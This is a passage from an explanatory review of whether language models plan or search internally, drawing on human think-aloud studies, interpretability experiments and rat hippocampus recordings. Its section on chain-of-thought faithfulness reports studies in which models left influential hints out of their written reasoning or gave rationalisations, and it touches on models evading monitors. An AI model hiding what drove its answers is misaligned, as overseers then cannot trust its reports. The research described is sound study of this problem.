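Like any longer context, filler adds breadth but not depth, so a model could use it to calculate several parts of a problem at once but not to carry out a longer sequence of dependent steps. Astra's large gain in mathematics therefore suggests that limited breadth was part of what held it back there. Astra gained much less on hashing, where the steps depend heavily on one another, as we would expect if depth was the main limit.

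In principle, filler could also support a parallel search, in which the model checks different candidates at different positions. Sudoku, KenKen, chess puzzles and the Tower of London would be good tests of this, but the reported filler results for Astra do not include them.

### Whether looping explains the jump

Subramani first suspected that contamination explained Astra's results, but Astra also did well on the newly invented questions. Shortly before Astra's release, news reports had said that OpenAI built it partly as a looped transformer, which repeats some of its layers. Looping would be an obvious way to improve unwritten reasoning, and Subramani came to consider it a likely explanation.

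Subramani suggests two ways looping might help. First, a looped transformer can return to its earlier layers. If a network stores facts about airports in its early layers but identifies the city in a question only in later ones, an ordinary transformer has already passed the layers it needs. Second, a loop carries the whole vector back to the start, and that vector can hold far more information than the single token a model adds to its text.

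OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, played down these reports by saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping. This implies that Astra has some looping, but Pachocki left the details of its design for later.

If Pachocki's statement is correct, Astra does not loop dozens of times through a stack as deep as GPT-4's. Looping could still play an important role, because a moderate increase in depth can have a large effect. On the trend that Merrill and Sabharwal found in small transformers, going from 12 layers to 24 would make the longest list of rearrangements a model can follow more than five times as long. The more relevant comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4 and did not give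 Sol's depth separately.

Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping but attributes most of its success to better training methods and data. He notes that OpenAI could have reached twice GPT-4's depth just by adding ordinary layers. He also describes a 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary transformers that need about the same compute to run. The looped ones needed an estimated 7 to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well, a modest but useful saving.

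That study supports Raschka's view of Astra's overall ability more than it settles the question about unwritten reasoning, because a design could improve text prediction slightly and multi-step reasoning a lot. Raschka describes experiments in which looping barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its answers to multi-step mathematics problems. In another model, using more than about eight loops helped little on a commonsense test but continued to help with mathematics and coding.

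Better training could also have produced the jump without any change in depth. A network may have enough layers for a five-step chain and still not learn to use them. Similarly, the larger models in Gong's memory experiments did worse on N-back than tiny transformers trained for it. Subramani reasonably objects that calling Astra more intelligent explains nothing unless someone identifies the mechanism that allows the extra steps, but training might have created such a mechanism in an ordinary transformer.

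The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because Astra differs from Sol in many ways. The best test would be to train two models with the same data and compute, and loop only one of them. If Astra is looped, OpenAI could also run it with fewer loops, though a drop in accuracy might only show that the model had not been trained to run that way.

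## Spoken and written records of problem solving

A model's chain of thought often reads like a search, with remarks about dead ends and decisions to try something else. People who solve problems aloud make similar remarks. Words come out one at a time, so both records would look serial even if the process behind them were parallel. More useful evidence about that process includes where the solver backtracks, what they leave out, and whether changing the record changes the answer.

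### A puzzle solved aloud

In a think-aloud study, people say whatever comes to mind while they solve a problem. Newell and Simon used the method with an addition puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D = 5.

Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, show how to turn a transcript into a problem behavior graph. Each box is a state of knowledge (everything the solver knows at that moment), and each line between boxes is an operation that produces new knowledge. Time runs from left to right, and when the solver goes back to an earlier state, the graph continues on a new row below.

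One solver's first 25 remarks produce only three operations (columns count from the right):

| What the solver notices | Operation | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Both Ds are 5 | Add up column 1 | T is 0, and 1 carries over |
| Two Ls plus the carried 1 make R | Add up column 2 | R is odd |
| Twice any number is even, so adding 1 makes it odd | Add up column 2 again | None, so the graph shows a step back |

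The graph leaves out some of what the solver did, such as writing down the zero and looking for a letter to work on.

People usually work out E next. In column 5, O plus E gives O, so E must be 0, or 9 with a carried 1. T is already 0, so E is 9. Simon and Newell report that successful solvers all find the digits in roughly the same order: T, E, R, A, L, G, N, B and O. They would follow this order if they always worked on the column with the tightest constraints. There are 362,880 ways to assign the nine unknown digits, and testing them all at five a minute would take about 50 days, but many people finish within ten minutes. They also have little to remember, because they can write each digit in place of its letter.

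Simon and Newell regard this shared order as evidence that people work serially with a small memory. But the puzzle's logic largely determines the order, so a system that worked on every column at once might work out the letters in a similar sequence. The record also contains little search in the narrow sense of trying out digits, because solvers can deduce most of them.

### Going back to the position on the board

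Between 1938 and 1943, Adriaan de Groot asked chess players, including two world champions, to think aloud while choosing a move in an unfamiliar position. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) describes how they would follow a line for a few moves, drop it and look at something else, then later return to it and take it further or consider new replies. De Groot called this pattern progressive deepening, and only the longer deliberations showed it clearly. In one master's record, the same first move comes up in all four phases of the analysis, from a first look at the position to a final check.

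Newell and Simon (1964) analyzed one record in detail in *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*. A college club player spent almost 17 minutes on one of de Groot's positions and considered 64 positions, including the one on the board. The player started a line of moves 23 times, but from only eight different first moves. Most lines ran several moves deep without branching, and the player nearly always returned to the position on the board before starting another.

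This pattern needs even less memory than depth-first search, which requires remembering the whole current route. A player who always goes back to the board only has to hold one imagined position and a brief verdict on each first move. Eight verdicts still would not fit in four working-memory places, so the player presumably stored some in long-term memory or forgot them. The player also has to replay old moves to get back to where a line stopped. Iterative deepening repeats earlier steps too, but it covers every route to a set depth, whereas these players followed a few selected lines.

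Simon and Newell argue that people search by progressive deepening because their memory is small. A program can keep a list of unfinished lines and always extend the most promising one, as the planner does in the plan-until-habit model. They report that one such program, which searched for checkmates, seemed considerably more efficient than progressive deepening. People don't use this method, and Simon and Newell think that's because storing the list in long-term memory would take too long. They also found that when the current state of a problem stays visible, people tend to continue from there and go back only when they are in serious trouble. Chess players analyzing a move can't shift the pieces, so they return to the position on the board. This difference between tasks is good evidence that memory limits affect how people search.

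De Groot instead explained that players examine a move again, more thoroughly, because they want firmer proof as they get closer to a decision. Early on, a quick look is enough for them to put a move aside. This saves effort, because many moves never need a thorough examination, and it would make sense even for a player with unlimited memory. The two explanations are compatible, since rising standards of proof can explain why players return to a move, and a small memory can explain why they replay the line instead of resuming where they stopped.

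### Hundreds of people playing the same game

Think-aloud studies traditionally had very few participants because transcripts take a long time to analyze. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, used language models to speed up the analysis. They recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, one solution for 12, 13, 2 and 8 is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Removing attempts with no relevant speech left 4,947 attempts by 541 people.

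Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each transcript into a graph whose nodes were the numbers still available and whose links were arithmetic operations. This took less than two hours and cost $74, while human coders needed more than eight hours to code just 50 attempts. The model's graphs agreed with the human ones less closely than the human ones agreed with each other, so the detailed results are somewhat uncertain.

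People rarely worked backward from the goal. Only 9% of attempts included a subgoal, such as making an 8 and a 3 to multiply together. People solved 65% of problems when they set one subgoal and 53% when they set none, though this difference was weaker or not significant when other models coded the transcripts. They also left large parts of the search space unexplored. They solved 59% of the problems that were possible without division but only 20% of those that required it. Of the people who failed on problems that required division, 47% had never tried dividing.

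These graphs can describe a search but can't prove that one took place, because Wurgaft and colleagues assumed from the start that people were searching. The researchers also note that a remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here" doesn't fit into the graph. Such a remark rules out many combinations at once, and Wentworth thinks people do most of their planning this way. The graphs may therefore make people's thinking look more like trial and error than it is.

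### Backtracking in chains of thought

Researchers have used a similar game, Countdown, to study how language models learn to search in text. The target number varies, so a player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on the game with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever a model did in its successful attempts. Both models played poorly at first, but after 250 rounds of training, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of problems and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

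Even before this training, Qwen's text contained more backtracking, checking of results, setting of subgoals and working backward from the target than Llama's. To test whether these habits mattered, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on examples that contained them. Llama then improved as much as Qwen or more. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the same habits. Equally long examples of meaningless tokens left Llama at about 30 to 35%.

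This is good evidence that the content of the written steps helps a model learn to search, and that longer text alone isn't enough. It doesn't show that a particular sentence affects a particular answer. When Llama's examples included all four habits, training made it backtrack and check its work more often, but set subgoals and work backward less often, two habits that people also seldom used in the Game of 24.

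Qwen's written record of its search became less complete during training. At first the model wrote out its checks, noting for example that a result was too high. Later it tried one combination after another until it reached the right one. It must still have had some way of recognizing the target, so part of the evaluation had probably moved into its forward passes, where it no longer appeared in the text.

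Researchers also have to decide what counts as evaluation. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a scheme for labeling the steps in written reasoning, has a single label for checking because most checks that models write concern whether a step is logically valid. But a searcher also needs to judge whether a valid step is worth pursuing. In the Game of 24, adding 12 and 13 is valid whether or not it helps the player reach 24.

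### Systematic search and wandering

A model that backtracks can still miss much of the search space. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call an exploration systematic if it makes only legal moves, reaches a solution and contains no unnecessary steps. They use a simple formula to show why occasional omissions become serious in large problems. Suppose a solution is d two-way choices away and the searcher has a probability q of keeping the right branch open each time. With m solutions, the chance of finding at least one is

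P = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

If q is 0.9, the results are:

| Choices needed | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 40 | 2% | 15% |

A model can therefore look almost perfect on small problems with many solutions and still fail on larger ones. The formula treats the solutions as independent, but skipping one branch of a real search tree may lose several at once.

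Lu and colleagues looked for errors in the written reasoning of six models on eight tasks, including counting, factorizing numbers and the Game of 24. They told the models to write their steps in a fixed format so a program could check them. Some models repeated attempts, continued from outdated states or returned to the wrong place after a dead end. One model alternated between the same two failed attempts 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

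The researchers asked six models to list every distinct ordering of a set containing duplicates, to measure how much of the search space each model covered. Coverage eventually fell for all six as the number of orderings grew, and it fell faster for the smaller models. The strongest models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well behind the best available, so the problem sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about current models.

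Models also compare better with people than the word "wandering" suggests. The chess player who started 23 lines from eight first moves would fail the test too, because the test counts retracing as unnecessary. So would the people who never tried division. Such errors show that a search is unreliable or incomplete, but they don't show that no search took place.

### What people can report

How much a record reveals also depends on whether people can report what goes on in their minds. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't identify the causes of their own behavior. One of their examples is an experiment by Norman Maier in which people had to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, but couldn't reach one while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging. Many soon tied a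 weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third of them said the hint had helped.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that it matters what people report and when. People who explain a choice afterward have to remember or guess its causes, while people who think aloud only have to say what is already in working memory. Thinking aloud may slow them down but shouldn't otherwise change how they think. On this view, if Maier's participants never consciously thought about the hint, they could have given an accurate running account of their thoughts without mentioning it.

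Wurgaft and colleagues tested part of this by having 60 people play the Game of 24 without asking them to speak. They solved 53% of the problems, compared with 49% for people who thought aloud, a difference that could be due to chance. Thinking aloud added about seven seconds to an average time of 118 seconds, but mostly the same problems were hard in both groups. An analysis of 94 earlier studies, co-written by Ericsson, also found no evidence that thinking aloud changes people's behavior.

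These results suggest that speaking barely distorts the process, but they can't show that people mention everything they consider. Newell and Simon thought that the number of chess positions considered might be up to twice the number mentioned. The origin of an idea is even harder to recover. A transcript can show that a player examined a knight move, but not why that move came to mind while dozens of others didn't. Think-aloud records are therefore fairly good evidence about the steps people take deliberately, but poor evidence about the recognition that suggests those steps.

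### Whether the text affects the answer

Models' written reasoning can also leave out what influenced their answers. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In a similar test on newer models, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added a hint to each question and looked at cases where it changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

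The parallel with Maier's experiment is close, but a model that leaves a hint out of its written reasoning might still use the written steps to do the arithmetic, even if the hint influenced its answer. To find out what the steps contribute, researchers have to change them, which is much easier with a model than with a person.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's chains of thought short or inserted a mistake, then let the model continue. If the answer depended on the text, it should often have changed. On some tasks it did, but on others the model usually gave the same answer, which suggests that the text had little effect. The answer could also have stayed the same because the model corrected the mistake or worked out the missing steps without writing them.

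Another method is to remove a sentence and have the model continue from that point many times. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues did this with mathematics problems and compared the resulting answers with those the model gave when the sentence stayed in. The most influential sentences were typically ones in which the model made a plan or went back to reconsider something. This is better evidence of search than a count of such sentences, because it shows that they change what the model does next.

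*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes text that a model needs for its computation from text that only rationalizes an answer. The small transformers studied by He and colleagues clearly needed their text, since their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the written results. The text from the tic-tac-toe player that misdescribed the board but still moved optimally was probably rationalization. A single chain can contain both kinds. For example, a model might calculate three prices on the page and then give a made-up reason for choosing one.

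A model's own summary is even less reliable. In the study by Lu and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many combinations in the Game of 24 but included only a small fraction of them when the researchers asked it to list its attempts. The full chain of thought is more like a person thinking aloud, and the summary is more like an explanation after the fact.

If a model writes candidates one after another, rejects some, and changes course when researchers alter an earlier step, then the model and its text together are running a serial search, even under the narrow definition. But each forward pass might only read the latest result and choose the next step, just as the person with the maze notes only had to think about one letter at a time. Or a pass might compare several candidates in parallel and write down only the winner. The text would look the same in both cases, so only the model's activations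 could show which happened.

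## Planning inside language models

When a language model ends a line of verse with a rhyme, it may have chosen the word before starting the line or found it at the last moment. The text looks the same either way, so researchers look for the plan in the model's activations. A probe can find information about the coming word, but only a causal intervention can show that the model uses it. Even then, the model could have arrived at the word by association. To show that it searched, researchers have to trace how it came up with candidates and worked out where each would lead.

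*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) illustrates the weakness of probes with a model that only counts upward in twos. A probe could predict the model's output many tokens ahead, even though the model would not be planning.

### Reading future words from activations

Early studies measured how much a model's activations reveal about later tokens. For example, a model will continue "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took the vector at "in" from one layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and inserted it into an unrelated text to see whether the model would produce the same words there. The method worked best when they also tuned the unrelated text to bring out the information. The model then produced the right later tokens up to about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a guess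 based only on the preceding word.

This test was fairly easy. The researchers supplied the correct words in between, so the model only had to produce, for example, "York" after seeing "New". They also used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy for the following token ranged from 26% when GPT-J was unsure of the next token to 95% when it was almost certain, so much of the success may have come from names and set phrases.

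A model can also have information about later words as a by-product of predicting the next one. To predict "New", it has to work out that the text is about New York, which also helps it predict the words that follow. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls such by-products breadcrumbs and contrasts them with pre-caching, in which a model computes something at one token only because it will help predict later tokens.

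Later tokens read from the activations at earlier ones, so when a model gets a later token wrong, training also adjusts the earlier computation. This can produce pre-caching, in which the model computes values before it needs them. Wu and colleagues blocked the adjustments to earlier computation, so the computation at each token was trained only to predict the next one. On an artificial task that rewarded computing values in advance, the restricted models did little better than always answering zero, while ordinary models made almost no errors.

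On real text, the restriction made little difference to a model the size of the smallest GPT-2. Its average prediction error (cross-entropy) rose from 3.28 to 3.40, equivalent to choosing among 30 equally likely tokens instead of 27. A model that could not use earlier tokens scored 5.33, equivalent to about 206 tokens. The small model therefore carried forward mostly breadcrumbs, but pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

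Pre-caching may explain why filler tokens help some models. But even clear evidence of pre-caching would not be evidence of search, because a model can prepare a value in advance without choosing between courses of action.

### How far ahead the information reaches

The planning horizon is how far ahead of the current output a network's activations carry information about what it will produce. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to read out a whole paragraph before Llama 3.2 3B had written it. They took the activations at the break between two paragraphs, put them into a copy of the model that had no other text, and let the copy write. They also trained a simple map from the activations to a format that another model could turn into text. They then measured how similar each result was to the paragraph that the original model wrote:

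| What the text was based on | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| The activations, placed in a copy of the model | 0.43 |
| The paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| The activations, read with the trained map | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations were therefore about as informative as the first five tokens of the paragraph. They mostly revealed the topic, so this doesn't mean that the model had planned five tokens. With the trained map, 76% of the texts were at least in a related subject area, but only 3% matched the original's details moderately well. When the researchers tried to read an outline of the whole answer before the model began it, they recovered little beyond the general subject.

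In Gemma 2 9B, information about the next topic appeared mainly in the activations at the paragraph break. Texts generated from the activations just before the break had a similarity of only 0.12 to the next paragraph, compared with 0.48 for those generated from activations at the break. The model may turn to the next topic only when it reaches the break. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful decoder could produce evidence of a plan that the model doesn't have, and that a weak one could miss a real plan.

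To keep a probe from doing some of the work itself, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed activations into a limited set of codes. They then calculated the mutual information between pairs of codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Here, a is a code for the model's activations while it reads the prompt, b is a code for its state just before it writes a particular token, and the sum covers every pair of codes. If the codes are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b) and the mutual information is zero.

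The researchers trained small transformers on two main kinds of task. In an artificial grammar, the models' activations contained only about a fifth as much information about the state ten tokens later as about the first. In a task that required finding a path through a network of points, the amount of information stayed high for the whole path. On short paths, the activations even contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as they might if the models worked backward from the goal.

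Each path problem had two correct solutions and one decoy, with no intermediate points in common. When ordinary models solved a problem, their activations contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct path they had not written as about the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was 1.45. These models seem to retain alternatives, which a search would need to do. But a model that works backward from the goal could find both correct paths without comparing them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't test whether changing the stored alternative changed the model's choice. They also use mutual information only for comparisons, because its absolute value depends on how they compress the activations.

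### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) goes further by intervening on the model's plan for a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

To trace how the model got there, the team trained a stand-in for parts of it, built from 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to one recognizable concept, such as a particular word. The trace suggested four steps:

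1. At the end of the first line, features for words that rhyme with "it" become active.
2. At the line break, these activate features for "rabbit" and "habit".
3. During the second line, the "rabbit" features strengthen features for comparisons, which help to produce the word "like".
4. At the end of the line, they strengthen features for saying "rabbit".

The stand-in is imperfect, so the researchers tested these steps in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" and dropped the comparison. They also injected words unrelated to the poem. After a first line about boxes of books, injecting "green" produced a line about shelves of stories, "vibrant and green". Across 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the injection worked only at the line break.

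This is good evidence that a goal guides the output, because the end word is active before the line begins and changing it also changes the words that lead up to it. It is also a small example of retargeting, since the researchers changed only the goal and the model usually wrote a line that fitted the new one.

The rhyming result is much weaker evidence of search than of planning. "Rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and is associated with carrots, so a network could activate the word by combining sound and meaning. This would be closer to parallel constraint satisfaction, in which pieces that fit together strengthen each other. Lindsey and colleagues don't report that the model represented how a line ending in "habit" would go, or compared it with one ending in "rabbit". Both words were active at the same token, so if the model compared them, it probably did so in parallel.

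A better test of whether the model evaluates candidate rhymes would use one that suits the first line but is awkward to end a sentence with. If the model works out how each candidate would constrain the second line, the features for the awkward word should weaken before that line begins. If it relies on association, they should stay strong until the model has difficulty completing the line.

The study also leaves open how often Claude plans its rhymes. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude had not planned the rhymes in the rest or because their tools had missed the plans. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are cases where it worked.

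### Whether other models plan their rhymes

A model doesn't have to plan to rhyme. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached the last word, so it seems to have been improvising until then.

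Most larger open models also seem to wait before using the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, the researchers took activations from a couplet whose first line ended in one word, such as "fear", and put them into a couplet whose first line ended in another, such as "fright". They did this either at the last word of the first line or at the line break, and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme:

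| Model | Changed at the last word | Changed at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on a copy of the rhyme at the line break, as Claude did. Five attention heads, most of them about halfway through the network, carried nearly all of this information from the last word to the break. The other models kept attending to the last word itself. Probes could still read the rhyme at the line break in the largest model of every family, so those Qwen and Llama models had the information there but hardly used it. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between the models is too large for that to matter much.

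A model that looks back at the last word of the first line could still use the rhyme to choose the words in the middle of the second. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested this in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. If the model had chosen the earlier words in the second line to lead to a word like "night", those words should still make an ending with that rhyme more likely. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance.

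Topic could explain part of this result, since a first line that ends in "night" often leads to a second line about darkness or stars. But Maar and colleagues also steered the models toward other rhymes by adding the average difference between the models' activations for two groups of rhyming words. The middle of the second line then changed to suit the new rhyme about as well as it had suited the old one. The two groups of words might also differ in topic, so this makes planning more likely but doesn't prove it.

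Hanna and Ameisen ran a stricter comparison on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. After steering a model toward a new rhyme, they checked whether the middle of the line it then wrote made that rhyme easier to reach than the original middle did. They found almost no difference. They concluded that these models identify a rhyme ahead of time but seldom prepare the line for it, although the largest ones showed signs of planning for short phrases such as "in the night". Both studies could be right if preparation is common but weak, or if it is stronger in Gemma than in Qwen.

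### Shorter plans in sentences and code

The evidence is clearer when a model has to plan only one or two words ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 14B usually got this right, while smaller models tended to write "a", which is more common. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and helped to produce "an". Suppressing them made "an" less likely. Making the same kind of features five times as strong where models had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models.

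Maar and colleagues also found that steering changed the article before the noun appeared, in all 23 models. But in Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that contributed most to rhyming contributed little to answering questions. Hanna and Ameisen similarly describe models' planning abilities as piecemeal. They suggest that a model learns to plan for a particular task when doing so improves its predictions enough to be worthwhile. This counts against a general-purpose planner, which should use much of the same machinery for a rhyme as for an article.

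Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B when it wrote computer code. They counted a feature as part of a plan if it promoted a later token and if suppressing it removed that token altogether, changed the next token and changed something in between. They applied this test to 60 simple programming problems that the model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the test was inconclusive for the other 36.

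In one problem, the model had to compute tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The correct formula contains the factor (n + 2). Suppressing features for "2" made the model drop the formula and write a different program, which failed. The base model, without instruction tuning, also had features for a minus sign, which led it to a wrong formula. Suppressing those features led it to the correct one. Two competing plans were therefore active, but the experiment doesn't show that the model compared them.

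The test may also label too much as planning. In the tetrahedral problem, it traced the plan back to the word "find" in the instructions. A language model can't read ahead, so at "find" it had apparently not yet reached the words that said what to find. An activation at that word can't be a plan for this particular formula, even if suppressing it disrupts the program. Nainani and colleagues warn that suppression sometimes produces nonsense and that some features represent several unrelated things.

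### Answering a question in two steps

Lindsey and colleagues traced a simple serial process in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered a question that needs two facts, the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The second step therefore used the result of the first, although the model also had a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

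A network can carry out these steps in the right order and still run out of layers. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues studied questions such as who was married to the performer of "Imagine". They found that models identify John Lennon in their early layers and only then start retrieving his wife's name. By then, the vector may have passed the layers that store the second fact. Copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the answers a model had got wrong. That figure counts a question as corrected if any of many possible copies worked, so some successes may be luck. Still, the result supports Subramani's suggestion that looping helps a model by letting it return to its earlier layers.

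These questions test only the serial part of the claim about internal search, because each fact leads directly to the next and there are no alternatives to search.

### Finding a path through a network

Planning algorithms are easiest to see in small transformers trained to find paths. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann and colleagues examined a six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters that they had trained to find the path from a tree's root to a goal. The training data contained 150,000 trees, each given as a list of links.

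The network works backward from the goal. It first brings together the two ends of each link so that it can look up which point comes immediately before any other. It then moves toward the root, one link per layer and up to five links in total, until it reaches the point where it has to choose its next step. If the goal is farther away, the network also works backward from several other points at the same time and joins the resulting pieces. If that isn't enough, it uses heuristics to make an informed guess.

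Causal tests as well as probes support this account. The algorithm is retargetable, since the network can find a path to whichever goal the prompt names. It also uses subgoals, because each step identifies the point the path must reach just before the one found in the previous step. But the network avoids most of the search by starting from the goal, since working backward through a tree involves no choices. In the maze with three ways on at every junction, a walker going forward might have to explore hundreds of routes, while someone who starts at the prize has only one way back to the entrance.

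*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a transformer with only one layer can produce a path from the root to the goal if it can write down each step. It first traces the path backward from the goal and then reverses it.

Networks with many routes to the same place do require exploring alternatives. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on such networks and extracted the algorithm the models had learned. For every point, the transformer keeps a set of the points reachable from it. Each layer combines these sets into larger ones, so the number of points the transformer can search grows exponentially with the number of layers. This closely resembles the parallel method in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof.

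These transformers do explore where different steps lead, so they come closest to search in the narrow sense. But they explore from every point at once rather than following one candidate at a time. They had more trouble learning the task as the networks they searched grew, and adding parameters did not solve the problem. Chain of thought did not solve it either, so the difficulty was not just a lack of depth.

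### Whether any of this is general-purpose search

None of these results meets the definition of general-purpose search, because none shows one process planning for a wide class of goals. Claude's rhyming is the most flexible example, because the researchers could give it a new end word and get a suitable line. However, all of these goals were words, and nothing in the trace shows the model evaluating possible lines. The path-finding transformers do contain planning algorithms, but each was trained for a single kind of problem. We can't assume that a large language model contains the same algorithms or would use them to plan a grocery trip.

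This is only moderate evidence against general-purpose search in today's best models. Tracing tools work best on short outputs with an obvious goal, and they could easily miss a search spread over thousands of features. The language models in these studies are also much weaker than GPT-6 Astra. Hanna and Ameisen point out that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because it supplies the correct next word even after the model has predicted the wrong one. A model trained by reinforcement learning has to continue from its own mistakes, which might encourage more planning.

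To show convincingly that a model has a general-purpose search, researchers would have to follow the same components across different kinds of problem. They could look for components that score possible next steps in a route puzzle, then check whether those components also score possible lines of a program. It would be strong evidence if changing a score changed the model's choice in both tasks, and if the same components also worked for a goal unlike any in training. Recording when the candidates become active would then show whether the model evaluates them one at a time or all at once.

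## Planning inside animal brains and game-playing networks

Neuroscientists can already detect when a rat's brain represents different possible futures. As the rat runs toward a fork in a maze, cells in its brain can alternate between representing the two paths ahead about eight times a second. This pattern would fit a serial search, but it also occurs when the rat has nothing to decide. Game-playing networks give clearer evidence that plans affect behavior, because researchers can alter a plan and see whether the next move changes. The plans in these networks look more parallel than serial.

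### One path at a time

The hippocampus is a brain region that supports memory and navigation. Many of its neurons are place cells, which fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot, so researchers who record enough of them can decode a location from the firing. This is usually the animal's actual location. But Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that when rats paused at a choice point and looked from side to side, the decoded location moved ahead of them, down one path and then the other. According to Nautilus' *In Brain Waves, Scientists See Neurons Juggle Possible Futures*, Johnson and Redish did not investigate whether the paths appeared at random or in a regular order.

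Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, recorded 1,756 cells in 12 rats that had to choose between the left and right arms of a maze. When a rat moves, its hippocampus has a rhythm of about eight cycles per second, called theta. As the rats approached the fork, cells for the left arm and cells for the right arm often fired on alternate cycles, switching about every 125 milliseconds. The first half of each cycle tended to represent the rat's actual location and the second half a possible future one.

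If each cycle represented an arm at random, four cycles in a row would still alternate perfectly one time in eight. Kay and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times. Only about 0.3% of the shuffled versions alternated as often as the real data. The alternation occurred while rats were running, without looking from side to side, and individual cells showed it more when rats were heading for the fork than when they were returning.

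The hippocampus therefore seems to represent these alternatives one after the other. But this maze offered only two, so the experiment can't show how a rat would deal with more. At the same rate, going through four arms once would take half a second. Another part of the brain could be comparing the arms in parallel. The arm the cells represented also did not reliably predict which way the rat then went.

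### Sweeps without a decision

Rats with no choice to make show much the same alternation. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (Vollan, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 16 rats looking for food in an open box. Most of the recordings came from the entorhinal cortex, which provides much of the hippocampus's input, and a neighboring area. In each theta cycle with a detectable sweep, the decoded location moved outward from the rat for about 22 centimeters, at an angle of about 24 degrees to one side of its head. The next sweep usually went to the other side. Some sweeps reached places the rat had never visited and couldn't get to. Sweeps also continued during sleep. Vollan and colleagues suggest that the alternation efficiently covers the surrounding space.

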